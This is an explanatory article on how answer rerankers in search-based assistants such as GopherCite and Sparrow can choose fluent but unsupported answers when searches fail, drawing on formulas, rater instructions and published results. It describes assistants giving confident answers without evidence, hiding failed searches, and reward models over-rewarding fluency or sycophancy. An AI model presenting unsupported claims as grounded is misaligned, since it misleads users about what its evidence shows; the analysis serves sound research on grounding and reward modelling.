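# Why answer rerankers can prefer fluent answers to supported ones in search-based question answering

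## How does a search-augmented assistant choose which answer to show?

A search-augmented assistant is a language model connected to a search engine. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves documents and adds text from them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from that text. Researchers call this grounded question answering because a reader can check each claim in the answer against the retrieved documents.

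Language models write by sampling, so the same model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Some assistants use this variation to draft several answers, known as candidates, then score each one and show the user the one with the highest score. An answer reranker does the scoring. It is usually a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human judgements about which of two answers is better. If the reranker gives the top score to an answer that reads well but has no supporting evidence, the user never sees a better-documented candidate, or an honest statement that the search found nothing.

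### One question through the pipeline

GopherCite is a question-answering system that DeepMind built in 2022 on top of Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter language model. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) documents each stage in enough detail to follow a single question through the system. One test question, from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, asks for a West Yorkshire town on the River Aire with a rugby league team.

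GopherCite forwards the question unchanged to Google Search and takes the top K results, with K at most ten. Web pages often exceed the model's input limit, so the system cuts each page down to a stretch of text around the snippet Google returned. Gopher then drafts N answers, where N is larger than K, using one page per draft and cycling through the pages. With ten pages and 64 drafts, each page is used for six or seven drafts.

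Each candidate consists of a short claim, a page title, and a quotation from that page. While Gopher writes the quotation, the software blocks any word fragment that would depart from the source text, so the quotation is verbatim. A verbatim quotation can still fail to prove the claim beside it. For the Yorkshire question, GopherCite returned the claim "Castleford" with a sentence from a page about the town. The sentence names the town's Super League team, the Castleford Tigers.

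Menick and colleagues trained the model to answer every question directly, so the drafts would not normally include an admission of ignorance. A page with nothing relevant on it still yields its share of claims and quotations. The reward model scores all N candidates and the user sees the top scorer. This procedure is best-of-N selection:

shown answer = the candidate yᵢ with the largest r(q, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

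Here q is the question, yᵢ is the i-th candidate and r is the reward model's score. With only one candidate (N = 1), there is no selection.

An answer reranker works on finished answers, but in search engineering "reranker" also commonly means a document reranker, which orders or filters the search results before the model writes anything. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026), for instance, trains a selector that assembles sets of five documents from 25 retrieved ones.

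*Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that selects both documents and answers. The system split the pages from 20 search results into six-sentence paragraphs, ranked the paragraphs by their word overlap with the question, and kept the top 50. The language model Gopher wrote four answers from each paragraph, and the system chose among the 200 candidates using probabilities that Gopher computed, without a reward model. The answer stage can select a correct answer backed by the retrieved text only if the document stage has found text containing that answer. The correct answer appeared in the 50 paragraphs for 85.0% of questions on Natural Questions, but for only 55.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one place.

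### Plausible, supported, fluent and true

GopherCite's raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported. An answer is plausible if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. It is supported if the evidence shown with it is enough alone to verify the whole answer.

The raters marked "Castleford" as plausible but not supported, presumably because the quotation covers the rugby team but leaves out the county and the river. The answer is still true, since Castleford is in West Yorkshire and stands on the Aire. Raters can also mark a false answer as supported. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer both plausible and supported.

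Fluency means natural, coherent and confident wording, and it depends only on the text. Menick and colleagues printed an answer about deaths in Olympic luge from a version of Gopher set up for ordinary dialogue. It describes a South Korean athlete losing control of his sled at about 60 miles per hour at the 2018 Winter Games in Pyeongchang and dying on impact. The prose is smooth and detailed, but the event did not happen. The athlete who died was Nodar Kumaritashvili of Georgia, who was training for the 2010 Games in Vancouver.

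An answer's support, unlike its fluency, depends on the documents it is checked against. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* that the same wording can be well grounded in one set of retrieved documents and unsupported by another. A scorer that receives only the question and the answer can therefore measure fluency but not support. At best, it can detect features of the text that tend to accompany support.

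Abstention means telling the user that the evidence does not allow an answer, which differs from refusing a harmful request. An abstention makes no factual claim about the subject of the question, so a test designed to check whether quotations support a claim is poorly suited to it. GopherCite decided whether to abstain only after scoring the candidate answers. If the best candidate's score fell below a fixed threshold, the system replaced that answer with "I don't know".

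### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model learns from preference pairs rather than correct scores. Each pair consists of two answers to one question and a label for the better one. GopherCite's raters saw the two claims with their quotations, marked each claim for plausibility and support, and then chose the answer they preferred or declared a tie.

Human raters had compared 27,425 of the 33,242 pairs in the training set. The team constructed the other 5,817 from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. In some of the constructed pairs, the two answers were identical, but one had its real quotation and the other had a fake quotation made of random sentences. A model can predict the label in these pairs only from the quotations.

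The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is to treat the difference between two scores as a prediction about which answer a rater would choose:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability is 50%. If answer a leads by one point, its chance of winning is 73%, and if it leads by three points, its chance is 95%. During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. When a leads b by one point, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose a and about 1.31 if the rater chose b. In the second case, the update to the network lowers a's score and raises b's. When a rater judged the answers tied, the GopherCite team set the target to an even split.

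This formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to every answer to a question would change none of the predictions, so the comparisons teach the model which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good. GopherCite's designers partly made up for this by also training the reward model to predict, for each answer on its own, whether raters had found it both supported and plausible. The total penalty was the average of the penalties for the two training targets.

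The formula has no term for evidence. Any feature that helps separate the answers raters preferred from the ones they rejected can raise the score, whether it is a quotation that settles the question or a better-written sentence. How much each feature counts depends on the raters' choices and on what the network can detect. The RLHF Book, a textbook on learning from human feedback, describes preference tuning as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

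GopherCite's reward model was a smaller version of Gopher, with seven billion parameters and an extra final layer that output the score. It received the question, the claim and the chosen quotation, but not the rest of the page, because the designers wanted it to work from the same material as the human raters. As a result, neither the raters nor the model had the surrounding text that would show whether a quotation misrepresented the page it came from.

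### How much reranking helps

Reranking greatly improved GopherCite's answers. On 115 questions from a filtered set of Natural Questions, raters found 50.4% of answers both supported and plausible when the system drafted only one per question. This rose to 80.0% when the reward model picked the best of 64 drafts from the same generator. The dataset's own answers, with passages that human annotators chose, scored 83.5%. The other test used 121 questions from ELI5, a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where questions need answers that explain. Reranking raised the share there from 36.4% to 57.9%. Each figure has a margin of error between six and eight points, so chance is unlikely to explain gains this large. Additional drafts brought diminishing returns.

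The Natural Questions result is evidence that a reward model of this kind doesn't respond only to fluency. About 90% of the answers on that set were already plausible, so most of the 30-point rise must have come from better support.

Some features of the tests favour the system. The people who rated the Natural Questions answers came from the same pool of 113 raters whose preferences had trained the reward model, so the test partly measures how well the model learned these raters' preferences. For ELI5 the team recruited new raters, which makes the 21.5-point gain there the cleaner result. More important here, the results mostly describe reranking on questions that were likely to have a good source, because of how the team filtered both sets. It kept a Natural Questions item only if annotators had found an answer to it in Wikipedia, and an ELI5 item only if the top human reply contained a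 link. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their ELI5 filter favoured questions that could be answered with support.

Choosing among several drafts improves accuracy even without a reward model. In 2022, Lazaridou and colleagues' system, which used a model far weaker than today's, matched the reference answer on 23.1% of Natural Questions items with a single draft, and on 38.4% when it chose among 200 drafts with its best scoring rule. Selection also helps on much harder tasks. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark of long web searches, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 9.3% of questions correctly in one attempt. Choosing the attempt with the highest model confidence out of 16 raised that to 24.6%. At least one of the 16 attempts was right for 38.3% of the questions, so the selection step discarded a correct answer on more than a third of the questions where one was available.

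A system can sometimes get better answers by combining candidates' scores than by picking the highest-scoring candidate. *KARL* (2026) compared best-of-N with a weighted vote, which pools the scores of candidates that give the same answer, and the vote did better. Voting suits short factual answers because it is easy to tell whether they match. Two paragraphs explaining why the sky is blue will almost never match word for word, so a system has more reason to choose a single candidate for that kind of answer.

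### Scores in current assistants

Published accounts of newer assistants describe the same kind of scoring during training. The model drafts several answers to a query, a scorer grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, trained the AI search of the Chinese platform RedNote this way, using a score that combines fixed rules with judgments by language models. The scorer's input includes the retrieved evidence as well as the query and the answer. OpenAI's *deep research system card* (2025) describes a grader model for the company's research agent that compared responses with reference answers or rubrics (written lists of criteria).

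These scorers have more information than GopherCite's reward model had, but they must still grade every answer, including answers to questions that the documents cannot settle. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests whether automatically generated rubrics give dishonest answers more credit than honest ones on tasks where an honest answer must admit that the evidence is insufficient.

The same difficulty arises in the Yorkshire example. If none of the ten pages had mentioned a rugby team, Gopher would still have written 64 claims, each with a verbatim quotation, and one would still have scored highest. The user would have seen that claim unless its score fell below the threshold. What makes a claim score highly when none of the candidates has good evidence?

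## What did Sparrow do when its search results were poor?

When a search returned only poor results, Sparrow's reranker sometimes chose an answer that the model had written without using them, so the user got a reply with no evidence. DeepMind built Sparrow in 2022 to extend GopherCite's methods from single questions to conversation. The paper that introduced Sparrow, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, mentions this behaviour only briefly but describes the selection procedure and the evaluation in enough detail to show how it could happen. Sparrow never became a product, and DeepMind considered it a proof of concept that was not ready to deploy, according to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*.

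### Eight drafts in one ranking

GopherCite attached a quotation to every answer, which would be odd in a conversation, where "What is the radius of Earth?" calls for a source but "How are you?" does not. Sparrow handled both kinds of message by drafting eight replies to each one. For four of them, it wrote a search query, received results from Google and based its reply on those results. It wrote the other four without searching, using only the conversation so far and what its underlying language model, Chinchilla, had learned in training. The reranker then scored all eight together, and the user saw the highest-scoring reply, along with its evidence if it was based on a search.

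Sparrow therefore used a single ranking to decide both which reply to show and whether to show evidence. It ranked the drafts after the search, by which time poor results could have spoiled the four search-based drafts, but not the four written from memory.

### The reranking formula

Sparrow's reranker combined two kinds of score. One came from a preference model, which had learned from raters' choices between replies. The others came from a rule model, which estimated how well a reply complied with each of a list of rules, such as giving no medical advice and using no stereotypes. For a reply s in a conversation c, the combined score was:

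score(s, c) = squash(preference(s, c)) × (rule₁(s, c) × … × ruleₙ(s, c))^(1/n)

The squash function turns any preference score into a number between 0 and 1, as the sigmoid does. This puts preference on the same scale as the rule scores and limits how much a very high preference score can add. With a sigmoid, increasing the preference score from 5 to 6 increases the squashed value by less than 0.01.

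The other factor is the geometric mean of the n rule scores, which is the nth root of their product. One very low score lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. If three rules score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43. The effect shrinks as the number of rules grows. Raters tested 18 rules in adversarial conversations. With that many rules all scoring 0.9, changing one score to 0.1 lowers the geometric mean only from 0.90 to 0.80.

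Neither factor directly measured whether evidence supported a reply, so evidence helped only as far as the preference model had learned to favour replies that used it well. Suppose, for example, that every draft has a rule factor of 0.9 and the best draft from memory has a preference score of 1, for a combined score of 0.66. A search-based draft with a good source might have a preference score of 2 and win with a combined score of 0.79. If the search finds only irrelevant pages, the best search-based draft might have a preference score of −0.5 and a combined score of 0.34, so the draft from memory would win with the same 0.66.

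Sparrow's rules can also lead it to answer without evidence. It often found convincing web pages supporting medical or financial advice, but a reply based on such a page could break a rule that a more cautious reply from memory would follow.

GopherCite answered "I don't know" when its best answer scored below a threshold. Sparrow instead chose the highest-scoring of eight drafts, however low that score was. A user would learn that the search had failed only if one of the drafts mentioned the failure and scored higher than the other seven.

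Raters can also prefer answers that are no better supported. DeepMind compared Sparrow with GopherCite on 121 of GopherCite's ELI5 questions, using a version of Sparrow that always searched and ranked four drafts, all with evidence. Raters found 54% of Sparrow's answers supported and plausible, against 59% of GopherCite's, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet when they compared the two systems' answers side by side, they preferred Sparrow's 63% of the time. Something other than better support must have caused that preference, and a preference model trained on choices like these would learn to reward it.

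### How the evaluation exposed missing evidence

Raters can judge whether evidence supports an answer only when the answer comes with evidence, so a system's support rate can improve if it drops its source whenever the source is bad. The DeepMind team also needed to find replies that lacked evidence but should have had it, so it questioned raters at two points.

Raters first read the conversation without Sparrow's reply and said whether the assistant should search for outside information, so this judgement could not depend on how convincing the reply was. They then saw the replies and judged whether each was plausible and whether any evidence shown with it supported it. Comparing the first judgement with whether Sparrow showed evidence gives four outcomes, since evidence could be wanted or not and shown or not. Most of the test messages were requests for information, so the team added 100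 conversational questions to check that Sparrow could also leave evidence out.

Raters also chose the reply they preferred, comparing three systems at a time. Alongside the system being tested were two versions of Chinchilla that relied only on a written prompt to act as an assistant, one that never searched and one that always did. The team worried that if raters saw only two replies, one with evidence and one without, they would pick their favourite format without reading carefully. With three replies, at least two share a format, so a rater who likes evidence may still have to choose between two replies that include it. But when Sparrow showed evidence, a rater who disliked evidence could still go straight to the one reply without it.

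### How often evidence was missing

Sparrow's choice of whether to show evidence matched the raters' choice on around 90% of 631 turns (a turn is one message and its reply). The DeepMind team considered this particularly strong because it had trained Sparrow only on judgements of individual replies. But the figure includes small talk, where the choice to leave evidence out is easy. When raters said evidence was needed, Sparrow showed it 84% of the time, and raters judged 78% of the answers with evidence to be both supported and plausible.

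The 78% excludes turns where the evidence was missing. Multiplying the two rates shows that Sparrow gave a supported and plausible answer in about 66% of all turns that needed evidence. The last column of the table gives this share for other versions of the system.

| System | Supported and plausible, when evidence was shown | Evidence shown, when needed | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Chinchilla, one draft | 70% | 70% | 49% |
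| Prompted Chinchilla, best of eight | 71% | 88% | 62% |
| Chinchilla fine-tuned on example dialogues, one draft | 57% | 84% | 48% |
| Chinchilla fine-tuned on example dialogues, best of eight | 76% | 91% | 69% |
| Sparrow, best of two | 68% | 87% | 59% |
| Sparrow, best of eight | 78% | 84% | 66% |

The reranker favoured answers with evidence on most turns other than those with poor search results. When prompted Chinchilla wrote a single draft and decided whether to search, it gave evidence on 70% of turns. Having the reranker choose among eight drafts raised that share to 88%, with little change in the quality of the evidence. The fine-tuned model's share also rose, from 84% to 91%.

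The full Sparrow system, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, showed evidence less often than the fine-tuned model did with the same number of drafts (84% versus 91%). Chance would not easily produce a gap this large, and the paper doesn't explain it.

### The turns without evidence

On 7% of the 631 turns, or about 44, raters wanted evidence and Sparrow showed none. The other published figures give nearly the same number. If the 220 answers with evidence that raters judged were 84% of the turns needing evidence, then about 262 turns needed it and Sparrow showed none on about 42 of them.

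In 51% of these cases, the raters changed their minds after reading Sparrow's reply and agreed that evidence would not have been useful. That leaves about 20 turns. The team read through them and found three common explanations:

- The question was one that Sparrow's rules discouraged it from answering, such as a medical question, and it had correctly declined.
- All the search results were of low quality, so the reranker picked a reply written without search.
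- The rater had simply mislabelled the turn.

Sparrow's developers gave no counts for these explanations. If each were equally common, poor search results would account for about seven turns, but the true number could be as low as two or three or as high as the mid-teens. The clearest documented case of a reranker dropping evidence after a bad search is therefore based on a small number of replies, which the developers themselves classified by reading them.

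Under the selection rule, a draft from memory must have outscored all four search-based drafts on each of these turns. It is less certain that the poor search results were the reason. The team didn't publish the eight scores for any of these turns or rerun the turns with better documents to see whether the choice changed. It also didn't report whether the replies were true, which matters for judging whether the reranker chose badly.

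### Why raters changed their minds

The raters who changed their minds may have been right to. Someone who reads only the question has to guess what kind of reply will follow. If the assistant declines to answer, asks what the user meant or gives an opinion, there may be nothing to look up.

The raters may also have changed their minds because the reply persuaded them. A confident, sensible answer can make a source seem unnecessary whether or not the answer is true. If so, evidence was missing on about 16% of the turns that needed it. If the raters were right the second time, the figure is closer to 8%.

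Other results from the Sparrow study make persuasion a realistic possibility. Raters held open conversations with Sparrow and with the version of Chinchilla that never searched, then rated how trustworthy each one was. They rated Chinchilla trustworthy or very trustworthy in 54% of conversations, although it never showed a source. Some of Sparrow's developers fact-checked 100 conversations with each system and found that 63% of Chinchilla's answers were true or mostly true, compared with 82% of Sparrow's.

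Later studies of chatbot users found similar behaviour. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people who were checking facts held their beliefs more strongly after seeing the AI's response. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students rarely opened or hovered over the references (both rates were below 25% for every assistant), and they often agreed with an answer without checking its sources. The study is small, and mouse movements are a rough measure of attention.

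None of this work asked people whether they still wanted a source after reading an answer, so it can't show which explanation fits Sparrow's raters. A study could test this by giving raters both true and false replies to the same questions. If raters dropped their request for evidence as often after false replies as after true ones, persuasion would be the better explanation.

### Search decisions in newer assistants

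Newer assistants usually decide whether to search before they write an answer, and they differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models released between February and May 2026. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of the prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

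Deciding early whether to search removes Sparrow's direct contest between drafts with and without evidence, but the model may choose wrongly because it must decide before it has any search results. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested this decision in five older commercial models, using multiple-choice questions about news that had probably appeared after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of these questions, while Mistral Small failed to search on 152 of 191.

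Every question in that test let models abstain by choosing "Not enough information to answer". With search, GPT-5 mini answered 83% of the news questions correctly, abstained on 14%, and got about 3% wrong. Without search, it still attempted about half of the questions, and 28% of those attempts were wrong. Models writing their own answers aren't given an option to abstain, so these error rates may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

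Even after a search, an assistant can fill gaps in its reply from memory. Amani and colleagues broke replies into individual claims and compared each one with the pages the assistant had retrieved. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of those pages. For ChatGPT, a language model acting as judge gave these unsupported claims an average factuality score of 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims backed by the citation next to them. Sparrow's users could see when a whole reply came without evidence, but readers of a reply that mixes supported and unsupported claims have to check each claim to tell which are which.

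Some systems make Sparrow's fallback an explicit instruction. *Return or Revise?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to compare a draft answer with retrieved evidence and either keep or replace the draft. The model must keep the draft word for word if the evidence supports it, or if the evidence is irrelevant, conflicting or insufficient. It may not abstain, hedge or discuss the evidence. Readers therefore can't tell from a returned draft whether the search confirmed it or found nothing about it.

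## Why does a missing document tip the choice towards fluency?

An answer reranker can only choose among the drafts it receives. When the search finds a good document, usually only some drafts draw on it, so a reranker that gives credit for support can favor the drafts that use it. If the search finds nothing relevant, no draft has support, and the reranker has to choose by qualities that still vary, such as fluency, length and tone. Sparrow's replies from memory after poor searches fit this pattern but are too few to establish it. The case for it rests mostly on arithmetic, the instructions that GopherCite's raters followed, and experiments with related selection tasks.

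### How support drops out of the comparison

Suppose a reranker uses this formula:

score = 2 × support + fluency

The formula and values below are illustrative and don't come from a real reward model. Support is 1 if the evidence verifies the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Fluency stands for everything that makes the wording attractive.

| Search result | Candidate | Support | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
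| Good document | Plain answer backed by the document | 1 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Good document | Fluent answer with no backing | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No relevant document | Answer leaning on an irrelevant quotation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| No relevant document | "I could not find this" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No relevant document | Fluent answer with no backing | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The same reranker gives the fluent answer a score of 0.9 whether or not the document is present. The fluent answer loses to the supported answer by a wide margin when the document is there. It wins when the document is missing because the supported answer is no longer in the pool.

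Giving support more weight would not help. If the formula multiplied support by 20 instead of 2, the plain answer would score 20.4 with a good document, but the three scores without one would stay exactly as they are. For any two answers a and b, the gap between their scores is

2 × (support of a − support of b) + (fluency of a − fluency of b)

and the first term is zero whenever the two have equal support.

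Even a rule that puts evidence ahead of everything else has this problem. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, built such a rule because they thought a single quality score hides too much. Their example is a chain of reasoning with three steps: Qatar hosted the 2022 World Cup, Qatar's capital is Dubai, and therefore the answer is Dubai. The chain reads well and its last step follows from the one before, so a judge could score it highly even though any relevant document would contradict it.

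For questions with retrieved documents, the rule defaults to the answer that most drafts agree on. The judge's choice replaces it only if that choice appears word for word in the evidence and the default doesn't. If neither appears there, the system tries a separately derived answer, which must pass the same check. If that fails, the system returns the default. With no relevant document, the user will therefore usually still get an unsupported answer, but one chosen for agreement among the drafts rather than for fluency. On 300 HotpotQA questions, the rule matched the reference answer 17.33% of the time, against 15.67% for the judge alone, a difference of five questions.

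A search can also return many pages on the topic but miss the one that a true answer needs. Menick and colleagues give this as one reason for GopherCite's answer that drinking Red Bull gives you wings. Few pages state that it doesn't, so a truthful draft has nothing to quote, while a false one can quote the slogan. In such cases, support favours the wrong answer instead of dropping out of the comparison. When asked how much of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because articles debunking the ten-percent myth exist. Both questions come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. With 16 drafts per question, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers on that test supported and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative.

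### More drafts make the winner look better

Drafting more answers normally helps because it raises the chance that one of them is good. If each draft has a 5% chance of making proper use of a relevant document, four drafts give a 19% chance of at least one supported answer, and 64 drafts give 96%. Without a relevant document, the chance is zero however many drafts the model writes, but the extra drafts still give the reranker more wordings to choose from.

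To see how much this matters in the example, suppose that no draft has support and that fluency varies from draft to draft along a normal curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The average score of the winner is then:

| Number of drafts | Expected top score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1.13 |
| 64 | 1.30 |

The top-scoring draft of 64 unsupported ones usually scores more than twice as much as a typical single draft, with no more evidence behind it. It can also outscore an answer that has some support. For example, an answer with partial support (0.4) and low fluency (0.3) would score 1.1, which would usually beat the best of four unsupported drafts but not the best of 64.

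*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general formula for how best-of-N selection changes a draft's chance of being the output. If a draft outscores a share u of possible drafts, its chance is multiplied by an amount proportional to u^(N−1). For a draft at the 99th percentile, the chance rises about 3.9-fold with four drafts and 34-fold with 64. For a draft at the 90th percentile, it rises 2.9-fold with four drafts but falls to less than a tenth of its original value with 64. Selection therefore favours whatever features are common among the highest scorers. The paper is about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but the formula holds for any feature. If all the drafts are equally well supported, something other than support must explain why the top scorers rank highest.

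Real reward models also make mistakes, and a larger pool of drafts gives them more chances to do so. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns of this, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common trend, reported in 2023, in which the quality of best-of-N answers rises and then falls as N grows. GopherCite's results are mixed. Its best setting was 64 drafts on Natural Questions but only 16 on ELI5, where raters found a smaller share of answers plausible as the number of drafts grew for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Those questions mostly had good sources available, so the result doesn't directly apply to failed searches. Still, the "fluency" in the example is whatever the reward model responds to, which may not be what people find reasonable.

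*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) is the closest experimental test of the effect of N. Rho and Lee had a small language model continue the openings of film reviews, and counted a continuation as acceptable if a separate sentiment classifier rated it positive. They trained their reward model on the choices of simulated labellers, who could pick one of two continuations or reject both, so a score above zero meant "acceptable". False acceptances, where the winning continuation scored above zero but the classifier rated it negative, rose from 104 with one draft to 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the winners improved.

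Their explanation is simple when no draft is acceptable. If each bad draft has a 10% chance of scoring above zero by mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 10% for one draft, 34% for four and 97% for 32. Rho and Lee's experiment used ordinary test prompts, many of which had acceptable continuations, so one would expect a smaller rise. The exact counts need some caution because, with the 88.0% precision they report at 32 drafts, 210 false acceptances would imply 1,750 accepted texts, but they say they tested 1,000 prompts. The task also involved no retrieved documents or human labels.

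### What raters did when neither answer was supported

GopherCite's rater instructions follow much the same logic as the worked example. If only one answer was marked both plausible and supported, raters were supposed to prefer it. Otherwise the choice was theirs, though they were encouraged to favour answers that were more helpful, needed less reading, or used more natural, fluent English.

These are reasonable tie-breakers between two well-supported answers, but they applied equally when both answers had failed. They also applied when one answer was supported but implausible and the other was plausible but unsupported, since neither met both criteria. GopherCite did produce supported answers that were implausible. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and supported this with a quotation.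 If the rival draft had been a fluent explanation with no evidence, the instructions would not have required raters to prefer the answer with the quotation.

A single GopherCite draft was supported and plausible 50.4% of the time on the filtered Natural Questions set. If two drafts succeeded or failed independently at that rate, both would fail in about 25% of pairs and both would pass in another 25%, so the tie-breakers would decide about half of the pairs and the support rule would decide the other half. On ELI5, where the rate was 36.4%, both would fail in about 40% of pairs. The real shares in the training data were probably different, because the pairs came from several generations of models and two drafts for the same hard question tend to fail together.

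The effect of such a pair on the reward model is easy to see if the score is a weighted sum:

r = w₁ × support + w₂ × fluency

Training adjusts the weights so that the difference between the two scores predicts the rater's choice. If neither answer has support, the w₁ terms cancel, so training can fit the choice only by adjusting w₂. In the constructed FEVER pairs with identical answers, the w₂ terms cancelled instead.

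Raters were told to put support ahead of fluency, and none of this taught GopherCite's reward model the reverse. But pairs of unsupported answers could teach it how to rank such answers against each other, which is the comparison a reranker has to make after a failed search. The instructions are on record, but how much raters relied on fluency in these pairs is an inference. Brevity or perceived helpfulness might have decided more of them than fluency did.

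Raters could also declare a tie, marking both answers as good or both as bad. Either kind of tie required the answers to be nearly identical, and the instructions urged raters to find a reason to choose. Training treated every tie as an even split, so two useless answers had the same target as two excellent ones. Only the reward model's separate task of predicting support and plausibility distinguished the two cases.

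Raters' limited attention could strengthen the effect. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses raters who notice only part of the difference in quality between two answers and otherwise follow a default, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers. The usual pairwise model can represent a consistent default, so the default becomes part of the learned score. The default reverses the ranking of a pair whenever it outweighs the quality difference that raters noticed. When neither answer has evidence, checking the quotations reveals little difference, so even a weak default can decide the label. The paper's result is mathematical and concerns idealised raters. It doesn't measure how strong such defaults are in practice.

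### Why the best of a bad set can score like a good answer

The reranker's score may not reveal a failed search if the reward model has learned only from pairwise comparisons, because the winner after a failed search won't necessarily score lower than the winner after a good one. It does score lower in the worked example, with 0.9 against 2.4.

Pairwise training uses only the differences between scores, so an amount b(q) added to every answer to a question q cancels:

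[r(q, y₁) + b(q)] − [r(q, y₂) + b(q)] = r(q, y₁) − r(q, y₂)

The amount added can differ for each question. In the worked example, adding 1.5 to the scores of all the answers written without a document would raise the fluent unsupported one to 2.4, level with the supported answer to the other question, and adding 2 would put it ahead. More comparisons of the same kind would never reveal the problem, because raters only compare answers to the same question.

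*ResponseRank* (2025) describes a broader version of the gap, in which raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, so the data can't be used to compare a poem's score with a program's. Rho and Lee's labellers could reject both texts, which supplied the missing reference point. Their model scores an answer as the logarithm of its chance of being chosen minus the logarithm of the chance that the labeller rejects everything, so a score of zero always means the two chances are equal.

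In practice, the amounts b(q) are unlikely to be completely arbitrary, because one network scores the answers to every question, and features that mark a good answer to one question often mark a good answer to another. Some developers also add information about absolute quality. GopherCite's reward model learned to predict whether an answer was supported and plausible, and declining to answer when its score was low raised the quality of the remaining answers. Sparrow's raters could flag comparisons in which every reply was poor, and its developers trained the preference model to give those replies negative scores.

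Such an anchor makes the score more informative, but plain best-of-N selection still picks the same draft, because lowering all the scores by the same amount doesn't change their order. The score's level matters only if the system also uses it to decide whether to show an answer.

### An abstention has to be drafted and rewarded

In the worked example, "I could not find this" scored 0.5 and lost by 0.4 points. It had no support because it made no claim to check against a document. It would have won if the formula had given honest abstentions a bonus of more than 0.4 after a failed search. With more drafts, the bonus would need to be larger because the abstention has to outscore every rival. If rival drafts vary in fluency as before, an abstention scoring 0.5 beats a single rival 37% of the time, but when there are three rivals, it beats all three only 5% of the time.

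GopherCite's candidate answers rarely included an abstention, because Menick and colleagues had trained the generator to answer directly. On TruthfulQA, raters judged 96.9% of its answers informative, a label that "I don't know" cannot receive. The rating instructions also described good evidence as a quotation that convinces the reader the answer is correct, so an abstention would have been unlikely to be rated both plausible and supported.

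Newer models do abstain, but not consistently. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and told them to answer only from ten retrieved passages. To make an unanswerable version of each question, the researchers removed the supporting passage and all others from the same part of the legal manual. They replaced them with other passages, some chosen at random and some found by searching for matches in wording or meaning. The models sometimes abstained on these versions and sometimes tried to answer anyway.

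A reranker may find the same mixture of abstentions and attempted answers in a pool of drafts. If, for illustration, each draft independently had a 75% chance of abstaining, a pool of four would contain at least one abstention 99.6% of the time and at least one attempted answer 68% of the time. In a pool of 64, an attempted answer would be almost certain. Even if the abstention rate were 95%, 96% of 64-draft pools would contain one. So even when a generator usually abstains, the reranker can select one of its rare failures to abstain.

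Whether a missing document tips the choice towards fluency depends on how the preference pairs are labelled. Franzone and colleagues created pairs in which abstaining always beats attempting an answer if the context is insufficient. When both models had attempted an answer to an unanswerable question, the researchers discarded the pair as a tie. In GopherCite's data, a rater could have decided the same kind of pair by choosing the answer in more fluent English.

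Models without this kind of training did poorly on ContextualJudgeBench, which asks a scorer to choose between two answers given retrieved text. Franzone and colleagues tested 14 general models and several specialist reward models, and found accuracy only marginally above chance. Most of the models favoured shorter responses. This may be partly because the general models scored each response by adding up the log-probabilities of all its words, which tends to penalise length. Either way, the result shows that a scorer without support to go on can choose by a quality other than fluency.

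### What happens in larger pools

A direct test of the whole account would keep the question and the reranker fixed, remove the supporting document, and check whether the top-ranked answer changes from a supported one to a fluent one. None of these selection studies did that. Franzone and colleagues removed the documents but compared answers in pairs, while other studies used larger pools of answers without removing documents.

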